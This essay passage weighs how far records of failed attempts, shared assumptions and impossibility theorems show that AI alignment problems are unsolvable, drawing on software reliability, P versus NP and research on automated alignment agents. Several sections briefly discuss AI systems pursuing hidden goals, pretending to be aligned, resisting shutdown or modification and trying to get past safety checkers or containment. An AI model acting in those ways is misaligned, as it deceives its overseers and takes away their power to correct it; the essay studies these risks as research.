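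*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of this idea. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

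Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given how often each program failed, we would expect about 126 such inputs if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle might be zero but forgot that it might be 180 degrees. The faults that the researchers examined first all involved programs from both universities. Even the student with the most experience of real-time systems wrote a program that shared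 several faults with others.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and said it showed N-version programming to be less reliable than the theory predicted, not useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misreported what they did. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would probably do little to prevent shared faults.

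The comparison with alignment research is loose, since these were small programs that nearly always worked. But they show that people who work separately can still fail in the same places, and that this can happen for two reasons. Some programmers shared a misconception, such as forgetting the 180-degree case, and someone without it would have succeeded. But some parts of a task may also be so hard that almost anyone would fail at them. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble. If attempts on a stalled problem all fail at the same point, the cause could be a mistake the researchers share or the difficulty of the problem itself.

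### Do newcomers to alignment bring new ideas?

One proposal for getting more independent attempts is to fund almost everyone who wants to try. Alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against it in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022). He agreed that a funder who cannot pick winners should make many uncorrelated bets, but thought that funding newcomers doesn't achieve this because most of them start with the same few ideas. He guessed that 75% of those who come from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. He wrote that people with a more theoretical background tend to reinvent schemes in which an AI infers what humans want from their behaviour, and that his own first idea was of this kind.

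If the 75% figure is right, the newcomers' first ideas count as at most 1.8 approaches by the second formula, however varied the remaining quarter is. But Wentworth labelled the post subjective and tentative, and nobody seems to have measured the actual share.

In the replies, the user evhub objected that training an AI to help with alignment is a group of whole research topics, not one bad idea. Two people who both start there might do work with little in common, so Wentworth's 75% could contain many approaches, depending on where one draws the boundaries between them.

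A more serious objection concerns how the field rejects ideas. Radford Neal suggested that if the standard argument against a proposal were wrong, newcomers who heard it from a mentor might drop the proposal and never look for the flaw. Quintin Pope thought that alignment researchers dismiss ideas too quickly and often for bad reasons. Wentworth answered that he gives the people he trains little feedback on their ideas, so that they don't get used to deferring to him. He also thought it usually right to drop an idea that looks unlikely to work, though one or two people might pursue it so that not everyone makes the same bet.

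Neal's point matters a good deal for problems where people reject proposals by argument, without running an experiment. If fifty people propose the same thing and all give it up because of one argument, the fifty recorded failures rest on a single judgement, which may be wrong. Independent proposals don't fix this if everyone relies on the same objection.

Another commenter, foodforthought, thought that insiders share not only hypotheses but also concepts, tools, analogies and a sense of what a good answer looks like. The commenter recommended pairing alignment researchers with senior people from other rigorous disciplines, and admitted to being one. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that the outsiders would have to differ from the insiders in more than their institution.

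### Where the effort goes

The best public overview of the field is *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third edition of an annual survey from the research group Arb, which sorts about a year of work into research agendas. Its highest staffing estimate by far is for "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training or steering it and then checking the output. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 full-time staff work on this "in some sense", with funding from most of the industry. The review's page *Weak-to-strong generalization* estimates that 2 to 20 work on that agenda, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

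The review lists 16 outputs for iterative alignment after a model's initial training and 44 for sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. But companies do much of the work on iterative alignment and publish only some of it. A funder who measured effort by publications would badly underestimate how much of the total goes into that one approach.

These figures are too rough to put into the formula. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and say they mostly captured work that is easy to write papers about. One organization complained that the titles listed as its outputs did not exist. The total size of the field is uncertain too. One reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) thought it left out dozens of organizations that do at least some safety work.

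The review's descriptions of what each agenda assumes may be more useful than its headcounts. Its page on steering covers methods that change a model's internal activity while it runs. Its page on inoculation prompting covers a training method that deliberately asks for mild misbehaviour, so that the model doesn't go on to generalize from it to worse behaviour. These are different techniques, but both pages give the same list of premises, word for word. Among other things, both techniques assume that:

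- language models don't seem very dangerous;
- training doesn't produce models that pursue hidden goals of their own;
- models find it hard to deceive people without practice; and
- alignment is a superficial feature of a model.

The reviewers wrote this list for iterative alignment as a whole, and individual researchers may well reject parts of it. But if the list is roughly right and training does produce hidden goals, both techniques could fail for the same reason.

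### Do automated researchers add attempts or copies?

AI agents can now make attempts at a rate that no group of people could match. In software engineering, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program, now that language models have made them cheap. If a thousand agents fail at an alignment problem, that may not count as a thousand independent attempts.

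There are reasons to expect far fewer independent attempts than total attempts. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that agents with the same weights, training and data may produce more correlated research than people do. The paper's main concern is overconfidence in safety. If many agents find that a system is safe and their findings are treated as independent evidence, the combined assessment could be badly wrong even if each finding is correct. Treating correlated failures as independent can also make a problem look intractable.

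Studies of idea generation support part of this argument. In 2024 Si and colleagues compared research ideas from language models with those of more than 100 researchers in language technology. Newer work, such as *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), is about ways to stop AI from making everyone's ideas alike. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares groups of agents that play researchers of different ranks. Groups with a senior leader converged on similar ideas, and so did interdisciplinary groups of experts. But when the agents worked as equals, those playing senior researchers produced more varied ideas than those playing juniors. The paper therefore attributes the convergence to the combination of expertise and hierarchy.

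The most direct evidence comes from agents doing alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude agents ten known faults in language models to reduce. The agents proposed 1,601 training methods, and the best method for each fault reduced the unwanted behaviour, including on a test the agents never saw. But within each fault, most proposals used the same kind of training. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. By the second formula, each set counts as at most about 1.1 approaches.

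The attempts overlapped partly by design. The agents read the same literature survey and could see each other's scores, so they built on whatever was working. This is sensible when something works, and it makes the cause of failure harder to diagnose only when every attempt fails.

Chen and colleagues also tried to make the teams more varied. In one experiment on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests), they gave each of the five agents a different idea from a human researcher. They sorted the proposals into eight families and measured variety by entropy, which is 0 bits if all recent proposals belong to one family and 3 bits if they are spread evenly across all eight. The teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to nearly four equally common families, while teams that shared one idea began at 1.5. The advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals.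 By the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to about 1.3 families.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had more success with a similar technique in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Nine agents worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Without assigned directions, they soon concentrated on a few types of method. When each agent started with a different direction, the agents kept using varied methods, improved faster and reached a better result. The two projects used different tasks and instructions, so it isn't clear why the variety lasted only in this one.

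Rejecting unoriginal proposals also works to some extent. When Chen and colleagues allowed only methods that another model judged surprising, the winning methods became much more novel. In a separate behavioural test, the new method for power seeking was far safer than the one found without the filter, but the new method for sycophancy was worse.

Ideas from experienced human researchers showed no clear sign of being more novel than the agents' ideas. On the same novelty scale, the humans' ideas averaged 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, while the agents' winning methods, without the filter, scored 39 and 42. A model assigned these scores, so they are only a rough guide.

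For now, a thousand automated attempts are better understood as a very thorough test of a few approaches. Such a test is still useful, because if agents have tried 150 versions of a method with different data and settings, poor execution is unlikely to explain its failure. But as in Wu's model, the failure of one approach, however thoroughly tested, is weak evidence about whether the problem is solvable. All this evidence also comes from faults that researchers can measure with a benchmark, and they cannot yet measure much of what they want from eliciting latent knowledge that way.

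### Sorting attempts by what they assume

To find out how many of a field's attempts were independent, someone has to read them and list the premises each one depends on. Attempts that would fail if the same premise were false should be grouped together, regardless of who wrote them or what technique they used.

This can produce unexpected groups. The Shallow Review places both steering and safeguards, such as filters that block harmful output, among the methods used while a model is running. Steering relies on the premises listed above. Safeguards are meant to prevent harm even if the underlying model has vulnerabilities, so hidden goals in the model would not automatically defeat them. Steering therefore belongs with inoculation prompting, although steering happens while the model runs and inoculation prompting happens during training.

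The review's *Orthodox Problems* page also sorts agendas by the problem they address. It lists 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 for an agent's incentive to resist shutdown or modification. Sorting by problem is a better start than sorting by author, but it doesn't show whether the 24 agendas rest on two assumptions or twenty.

Most attempts depend on several premises, so they will belong to several groups. A grid can show this, with a row for each attempt, a column for each premise, and a mark wherever the attempt needs the premise. The main concern is any premise marked in every row. Some of these shared premises will come from the formulation of the problem, because everyone who accepts a formulation accepts its assumptions. The grid can also record the objection that defeated each proposal, since many rejections may depend on a single argument. Until someone has done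 this, nobody can say how many independent attempts the 197 proposals in the contest on eliciting latent knowledge amount to, or how much the defences against adversarial examples add beyond their dominant method, adversarial training.

Hardware engineers already do something similar. Knight and Leveson pointed out that these engineers look for causes that would disable several backup systems at once and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the systems fail independently.

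An assumption that every attempt shares is also worth testing directly. In the example of the 50 failures, the estimated chance that the problem is solvable was 55% because nobody knew whether the assumption was true. Suppose someone finds a way to check it, and that its truth doesn't affect whether the problem is solvable. If the assumption is false, the 50 failures are no longer evidence against solvability, and the estimate returns to 80%. If it is true, the estimate falls to 2%. A fifty-first attempt based on the same assumption would leave the estimate at 55% unless the attempt succeeded.

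## Is a known reason for failure stronger evidence than a long record of failure?

Learning why some attempts failed can change an estimate far more than seeing similar attempts fail. *Structural evidence* is an argument or theorem that explains why a whole class of attempts must fail. Unlike a track record, it covers attempts that nobody has made yet. For example, there are so many round trips through 60 addresses that a courier firm could never find the shortest by listing them all, but that number is not evidence against the firm's other methods.

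### What an explanation changes

In the last section's example, 50 failed attempts that shared a doubtful assumption lowered confidence that a problem was solvable from 80% to 55%. Suppose somebody now proves that no attempt based on this assumption can succeed. The effect on the estimate depends on the reason:

- If a computer produced the proof and nobody can follow it, people learn that the attempts were bound to fail but not why. The estimate moves only from 54.8% to 54.5%, because 50 failures had already made this nearly certain.
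- If the reason is that the assumption is false, and this has no bearing on other approaches, the estimate goes back up to 80%.
- If the reason lies in the problem itself and would defeat any approach, the estimate drops to zero, or near it if the argument might contain a mistake.

A known reason for failure is usually stronger evidence than a long record of failure, because no number of similar failures can show whether the fault lies in the methods or in the problem. A known reason can point to either one.

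Once people can explain why a class of approaches fails, further failures in that class are not evidence about whether the problem is solvable, because they would happen either way. Someone who cites both the explanation and the 50 failures it explains is counting the same evidence twice. New attempts in the class are useful only for testing the explanation, which a single success would disprove.

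### Three barriers to one proof

Computer scientists have both kinds of evidence about P versus NP, a major open question in mathematics. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of questions for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. For example, "Is there a round trip through these addresses shorter than 100 kilometres?" is in NP because a computer can check a proposed trip by adding up the distances. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding out whether such a trip exists. The question is also *NP-complete*, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every question in NP.

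Most experts think that P and NP are different. *P ?= NP*, a survey by Scott Aaronson (2017), cites a 2012 poll in which 126 said so and 9 disagreed. But nobody has proved it, and three theorems show that whole families of techniques cannot prove it.

Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found the first barrier, *relativization*, in 1975. Many early proofs about computation have one machine simulate another step by step, without using facts about how the other machine works inside. Such a proof stays valid if both machines can consult the same *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers some type of question in a single step. Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. A proof that stays valid with every oracle therefore cannot settle whether P equals NP.

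In the 1980s researchers turned to circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, and tried to show that some problem in NP needs too many gates. They succeeded for weak types of circuit but not for more powerful ones. In 1993 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why, with a barrier they called *natural proofs*. The successful proofs also supplied a fairly efficient test that could recognize many random functions as hard to compute. But powerful circuits can probably compute *pseudorandom* functions, which are easy to compute and look random to any such test. A test that worked against powerful circuits would distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones, and could then be used to factor large numbers far faster than researchers think possible. So a natural proof that factoring is very hard would also give a faster way to factor. The barrier depends on the unproved assumption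 that factoring, or some similar problem, is hard.

Around 1990 a new technique avoided the relativization barrier by turning logic into arithmetic. "x and y" becomes x times y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x, so a formula defined only for 0 and 1 can be evaluated at other numbers too. Researchers combined this technique with the older logical methods to prove results that neither barrier could block. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson found a third barrier, *algebrization*. They considered oracles that also answer the arithmetical version of each question. Proofs that use the new technique stay valid with these oracles, but one such oracle makes P equal to NP, so the technique cannot prove that they differ.

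None of the three theorems shows that a proof is impossible. Aaronson writes that they reveal "weaknesses in certain techniques", not in the foundations of mathematics, and he thinks it unlikely that the question is unprovable. In 2011 Ryan Williams proved a result that gets past all the known barriers. He used a slightly faster algorithm for one problem to show that no small circuits of a certain type exist for another. Nobody knows whether the natural proofs barrier applies to circuits of that type. His result is still very far from the goal, because it concerns a class of problems much larger than NP and circuits much weaker than a proof would have to cover. But it used an approach outside the families of techniques that the theorems had ruled out.

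### Two records of failure with different weights

P versus NP has two records of failure. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, and nobody has found a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, which would prove them equal. Some people conclude that the evidence is balanced and that anyone may believe either answer.

Aaronson disagrees, because the two failures are not equally surprising. Impossibility proofs often come centuries after people first ask for them, as happened with squaring the circle. The barriers also explain why the techniques people have tried could not work. The lack of a proof is therefore weak evidence against impossibility.

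The lack of an efficient algorithm for NP-complete problems is harder to explain if P equals NP, because the software industry has had good reason to look for one for the past half century. For several other problems, including testing whether a number is prime, programmers had methods that were fast in practice decades before anyone fully understood why they worked.

Aaronson gives the most weight to a different record. Researchers have shown that thousands of problems are NP-complete and that thousands of others are in P. If a single problem had turned up on both lists, P would equal NP. The task in a puzzle called 3SAT is to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. A simple fast algorithm can always satisfy seven eighths of them. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that P would equal NP if a fast algorithm were guaranteed to beat that fraction by any fixed margin, even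 if the guarantee covered only lists where all the conditions can be satisfied together.

A record like this can be stronger evidence than a loose explanation. Each new result could have disproved the belief that P and NP differ, and the results came from work on a very wide range of problems. Few alignment problems have a record of this quality.

### An argument, a counterexample or a theorem

Structural evidence can be an informal argument, a recurring counterexample or a theorem, and work on P versus NP has produced all three.

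Aaronson offers an informal argument for why the proof is so difficult. Many problems that look almost the same as NP-complete ones have ingenious fast solutions, so nearly any reason for thinking the NP-complete ones are hard would also apply to the easy ones. The argument is plausible and covers even proofs that nobody has attempted. But it covers only the lines of reasoning that he and others can imagine, and someone may think of a different one.

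A recurring counterexample is a case that defeats one proposal after another. People have announced hundreds of flawed proofs that P and NP differ. Aaronson reports that every one he knows of could be rejected because it would also have "proved" that some easy problem is hard. When Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof in 2010, critics noticed that the statistical patterns he relied on also appear in XORSAT, a puzzle with a known fast solution. They could tell that the proof contained an error before anyone had found it. A recurring counterexample is a quick test for the next proposal and a sign that the earlier ones shared a fault, but it doesn't show that the next one will fail. The same is true of the scenario that defeated many proposals for eliciting latent knowledge.

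A theorem can rule out every approach in a precisely defined class. In a 1987 preprint, Swart claimed to prove that P equals NP by turning the travelling salesman problem into a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve quickly. In response, Mihalis Yannakakis proved that no *symmetric* linear program of manageable size can represent the problem in the way Swart needed. His proof ruled out Swart's approach, including versions nobody had written, but left open programs that were not symmetric. Fiorini and colleagues ruled those out in 2012. Linear programs might still help in some less direct way, and Aaronson thinks ruling this out would be about as hard as proving that P and NP differ.

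Even a theorem is relevant only if its definitions are. Theorems about alignment also have to be checked to see whether their conditions exclude any solutions.

### Do alignment plans share one flaw?

The broadest structural claim in alignment is that nearly all current plans fail for the same reason. Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues this for about a dozen plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*.

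Soares calls the missing difficulty the *sharp left turn*. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to work in many areas far from its training, but the goals its developers tried to give it will not carry over in the same way. He compares this to human evolution, which favoured people who had children but produced people clever enough to invent birth control.

He asks what would happen to each plan after the sharp left turn. If developers train a model to be truthful, he sees no reason for truthfulness to persist better than any other goal. If they train a second component to report the model's knowledge, the model may begin to use concepts that the component cannot interpret. A component capable enough to interpret them would have gone through its own sharp left turn and might no longer report accurately. Dividing AI into many narrow services avoids the difficulty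 without solving it, and he expects someone else to build a more dangerous system first.

Soares uses the sharp left turn as a recurring counterexample, but the turn is a prediction, whereas XORSAT is known to have a fast solution. Someone who gives the turn a 40% chance could agree that every plan would fail if it happened, and still think that some of them would probably work in the other 60% of cases. Soares's reading of the plans also needs checking, because he wrote most of the post as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, warned that he was probably misunderstanding them, and did not get comments from most of them.

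Soares calls the problem "normally hard" rather than intractable, and expects failure because so few people are working on it. He sees some exceptions, such as John Wentworth's search for a common format for concepts that would let people understand an AI's thinking. Soares doubts that this will succeed, but says that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated plans of this kind, he would start to think the odds were favourable. Even if each plan had only a 2% chance of success, a hundred independent plans would have an 87% chance of producing at least one success.

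Yudkowsky also thinks alignment is possible in principle. He thinks people could solve it with a century and unlimited retries, but that nobody can solve it in time, and he expects the first serious failure with a sufficiently powerful system to kill everyone.

### How far the argument reaches

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that many projects don't make progress on the key difficulties, and that no current plan is likely to work without a lot of revision. But he thinks Yudkowsky draws much stronger conclusions than the evidence allows.

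Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how much the record of failure shows. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's confidence comes largely from his own experience of working on the problem. He argues that society has put very little effort into alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. On this view, MIRI's failure to find a formula for *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, is weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. In the terms of Dawid and colleagues' model, the problem may have been too hard for the researchers who tried to solve it.

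The argument that almost nobody has worked on the problem has become weaker since 2022. The Shallow Review estimates that more than 500 staff work on iterative alignment alone. But if Soares is right that this kind of work doesn't address the central difficulty, those people have added few attempts to solve it.

Christiano also objects that Yudkowsky often criticizes one way of carrying out a project and then dismisses the whole line of research. Future researchers will be free to choose the details, so a critic who claims that tools for reading a model's internal workings cannot help has to show that the objection would apply to versions nobody has designed yet. Yannakakis did this for symmetric linear programs, but nobody has done it for the plans on Soares's list.

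The third disagreement is about what kind of AI people will build. Christiano thinks alignment need not survive a drastic jump from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more capable. Soares expects many of the gains in capability to come from outside of training, just as people gained most of their modern abilities from culture and textbooks rather than their genes.

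Gradual progress so far wouldn't settle this, because progress could be gradual until a system can do research on its own and then jump. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that the two sides differ mainly over how hard it would be to stop at that point, before the system is much more capable than people.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | What would count against it |
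|---|---|---|
| An AI's goals will not survive a sharp rise in its abilities (Soares) | Structural: an informal argument and a comparison with evolution | Systems that gain abilities far outside their training and keep the intended goals |
| Most plans don't address this difficulty (Soares) | Structural: a reading of what each plan assumes | Researchers showing which step of their plan would keep the goals in place |
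| Corrigibility is unworkable because MIRI found no formula for it (Yudkowsky, as Christiano reports him) | Record | A working design, or signs that MIRI lacked the skills or resources to find one |
| Nobody knows yet how hard alignment is, because people have tried so little (Christiano) | Record | Failure by many capable groups using different approaches |
| Alignment doesn't have to survive a drastic jump, because training can continue as abilities grow (Christiano) | Structural: an assumption about how developers will build AI | Large gains in ability that arise outside training, or too fast for training to keep up |

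The first claim is the hardest to test. Soares says he doesn't expect much more warning than people already have, so good behaviour by today's models is only weak evidence against his view. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments before the dangerous stage, for example by studying in advance how a model might pretend to be aligned. If he is right, they can check parts of the structural argument while mistakes are still recoverable.

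Even so, Christiano gives a reason to be cautious about estimating alignment's difficulty from other fields. Researchers usually choose problems that seem just within reach, but people chose alignment because it is important, without first making sure it was solvable. A funder who judges its difficulty by how often ordinary research projects succeed will probably be too optimistic, even if MIRI's own failures show little about how hard it is.

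## When does an impossibility theorem rule out a solution to an alignment problem?

An impossibility theorem proves that no method of a certain kind meets a certain list of requirements. People who cite the theorem usually care about the underlying problem rather than this one formulation of it. If they can drop a requirement or use a different kind of method, the theorem doesn't rule out a solution.

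### A test of scope

Five questions help to determine whether a theorem rules out a particular solution:

- Which systems does it cover? A theorem about programs that may run forever does not cover a program with a time limit.
- Does it concern every system, or the one being built? Even if no method can check every program, engineers may be able to check the one program that a company wants to release.
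- How certain must the guarantee be? Even if no method is right every time, there may be one that fails once in a trillion uses.
- What information and resources does it allow? A method that fails with yes-or-no answers may work with more detailed ones.
- Do we need all of its conditions? Five requirements may conflict although people would be satisfied with four.

The theorem doesn't rule out a solution that escapes it on any one of these points, but the solution may still not work. Some ways of escaping the theorem also have drawbacks that outweigh the solution's benefits.

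### Computers that have to agree

A theorem about computer networks shows how the test works. Suppose a bank keeps copies of an account on five computers, which must agree on whether to accept a withdrawal. They communicate by sending messages, and one may crash. Computer scientists call this the *consensus* problem. The University of Rochester's lecture slides *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* list three requirements: every working computer must eventually decide, they must all make the same decision, and a working computer must have proposed that decision.

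People already knew how to reach consensus among computers on *synchronous* networks, where messages arrive within a known time. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) proved that consensus cannot be guaranteed on *asynchronous* networks, where a message may take any length of time. Every protocol may run forever without a decision, even if only one computer can crash. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the paper settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years.

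The proof relies on the fact that a computer waiting for a message cannot tell a crashed sender from a slow one. If all five computers propose the same answer, that answer must be the decision. So if every set of proposals had a fixed outcome, changing the proposals from "no" to "yes" one computer at a time would have to switch the outcome at some step. But the computer whose proposal changed at that step might crash before sending anything. The other four would then have the same information before and after the change, so they would decide the same way. At least one set of proposals must therefore leave the outcome open. Fischer and colleagues then show that whenever the outcome is open, an unlucky order of deliveries can keep it open forever, even though every message eventually arrives.

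Computers still reach this kind of agreement every day, using protocols that don't meet all of the theorem's conditions. The theorem covers protocols without randomness, on networks with no limit on how long messages take, and it requires a decision in every possible run, however unlikely. In 1983 Michael Ben-Or published a protocol in which the computers toss coins when they are deadlocked, which reduces the probability of running forever to zero. If each round of tosses has a one-in-four chance of ending the deadlock, the chance that it lasts for 20 rounds is 0.3%. In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer described protocols that never produce conflicting decisions, and that reach a decision once messages have been arriving on time for long enough.

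A bank can accept a slow withdrawal because it is less of a problem than two computers with different balances. The theorem helped engineers see which guarantee they had to weaken, and a later proof that perfect program obfuscation is impossible did the same for cryptographers.

### Can a program recognize every harmful program?

Several impossibility claims about alignment derive from the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program and input. If someone had a checker that could, they could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, stopping if the verdict is "runs forever" and looping if it is "stops", so the checker would be wrong about this program either way.

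Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to nearly everything a program might do. A property of a program's behaviour, such as never printing an odd number, is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. For any non-trivial property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

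*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I, isolated from the outside world, and then harms people. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops on I. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program causes harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. With small changes, the same construction works for other non-trivial properties and proves Rice's theorem.

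To get from this result to the claim in their title, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, must be able to simulate every possible program, and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. They know that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think a system this restricted could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

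Even so, they accept that an approximate method might have an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. They also point out that people use their phones every day even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a nuclear war.

The main objection is that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while developers have to check a particular one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have likewise proved that an operating system was implemented correctly.

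For any single program, a correct checker exists, because either the one that always answers "harmful" or the one that always answers "harmless" must be right. But engineers need a proof about that program to find out which. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, but it doesn't guarantee one either.

CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, since developers could design it not to. People can in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, and this doesn't make them unpredictable. Even a system that does run arbitrary programs can run them where they have few opportunities to do damage. For example, a program with no way to send messages won't send any, whatever it computes.

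The objection refutes the claim that containment is mathematically impossible. It doesn't show that containment is practical, and CSER acknowledges that complex programs may have consequences nobody foresees.

### Systems designed to be checked

Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle if developers design a system to be checkable from the start. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems only from components and operations that provably preserve the desired property. They also propose that every system should be guaranteed to stop within a limited number of steps.

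An ordinary neural network does a fixed number of calculations and then stops. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output, so whether any output fails the check is decidable. But this method is impractical even for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, where it would take about 40 trillion years at a billion images per second.

Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to check each output as the system produces it. A *judge* function accepts or rejects the output, and the system replaces a rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. The final output always satisfies the judge, whatever the network does. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because nobody has to predict the network's behaviour in advance.

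This guarantee depends on a function that correctly recognizes acceptable outputs. Melo and colleagues assume that such a function already exists, and they admit that writing it is the main practical difficulty. For a chatbot that gives advice on chemistry, the function would have to anticipate what people might do with the answers.

Loops can also break the guarantee. A language model stops after each answer, but an agent that keeps calling the model may never stop. A judge that approves single answers also hasn't approved the whole sequence. Limiting the total number of steps makes the agent's behaviour decidable again. Melo and colleagues say this makes the agent possible to check in principle but doesn't make it aligned.

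They also suggest a utility function with a penalty that grows over time, until stopping is always better than continuing. Unlike a step counter, this works only if the system pursues the utility function its developers wrote, which alignment researchers don't yet know how to guarantee.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting AI to finite systems that stop does not solve the problem. He agrees that exhaustive search can check any one finite system, though the search may be impossibly long. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine in general whether a statement holds in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a safety guarantee for a self-modifying AI would have to cover every finite configuration, because the AI might turn itself into any of them.

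He also proves that, if a self-modification rule sometimes destroys a safety property, then under certain conditions no algorithm can determine for every program whether the rule will leave the program's safety status unchanged. He concludes that a system can have a lasting safety certificate only after its behaviour has stopped changing.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a rule adds 2 to whatever number a program prints, except that it turns a program that prints 0 into one that prints 1. This rule doesn't always preserve the property of printing an even number, and it meets the other conditions of his theorem. But if the rule is applied repeatedly to a program that prints 2, the program will print 4, then 6, then 8. It never stops changing, and it is easy to prove that it will always print an even number.

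The theorem rules out a single procedure that predicts the effect of every modification. Developers could instead allow only modifications that come with a proof that the property survives. They would have to reject some safe improvements because nobody could find a proof, and it isn't clear how much this would limit how far the system could improve.

### When a short program is impossible to certify

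A single program can still be too hard for anyone to check, even if it is short. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The program tests the even numbers in order and performs a forbidden action if it finds a counterexample, so it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture remains unproved, so nobody can certify the program.

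Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that reads the code of an AI's programs and decides whether they may run. It must support each approval or rejection with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For the rule "never perform the forbidden action", every violation can be proved by running the program until it breaks the rule, but no system of evidence covers every program that obeys. It is even harder to check that a program never reveals a secret or that it eventually answers every request. For these two rules, no system of evidence covers all the violations, and none covers all the programs that obey.

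If a program may run for only an hour, though, someone can run it in isolation for an hour and see whether it breaks the rule. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster than this on every program. If one were, a program could run the checker on itself and still have time within the hour to do the opposite of what it predicted.

The gatekeeper also doesn't have to classify every program. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The Goldbach program can stay off the list, since nobody is likely to need it. Whether a suitable list exists depends on which programs people need.

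In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficult cases were adversarial rather than typical. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI trying to get past a checker would not write random programs. A checker that rejects every program it cannot verify also protects against such an AI, but it will reject some useful programs.

### One ranking for everyone

Other theorems concern what an AI system should aim for, and would apply even if developers could check its behaviour perfectly. The best known is Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951. Suppose several people rank three or more options, and a rule combines their rankings into one collective ranking. Arrow set four conditions:

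- The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B.
- The collective order of A and B must depend only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where anyone puts C.
- No one person's preferences may always determine the collective ranking.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting, for example, doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose a developer asks three people to score, from 0 to 10, three possible chatbot answers to a medical question.

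| | Cautious answer | Blunt answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 8 | 0 |
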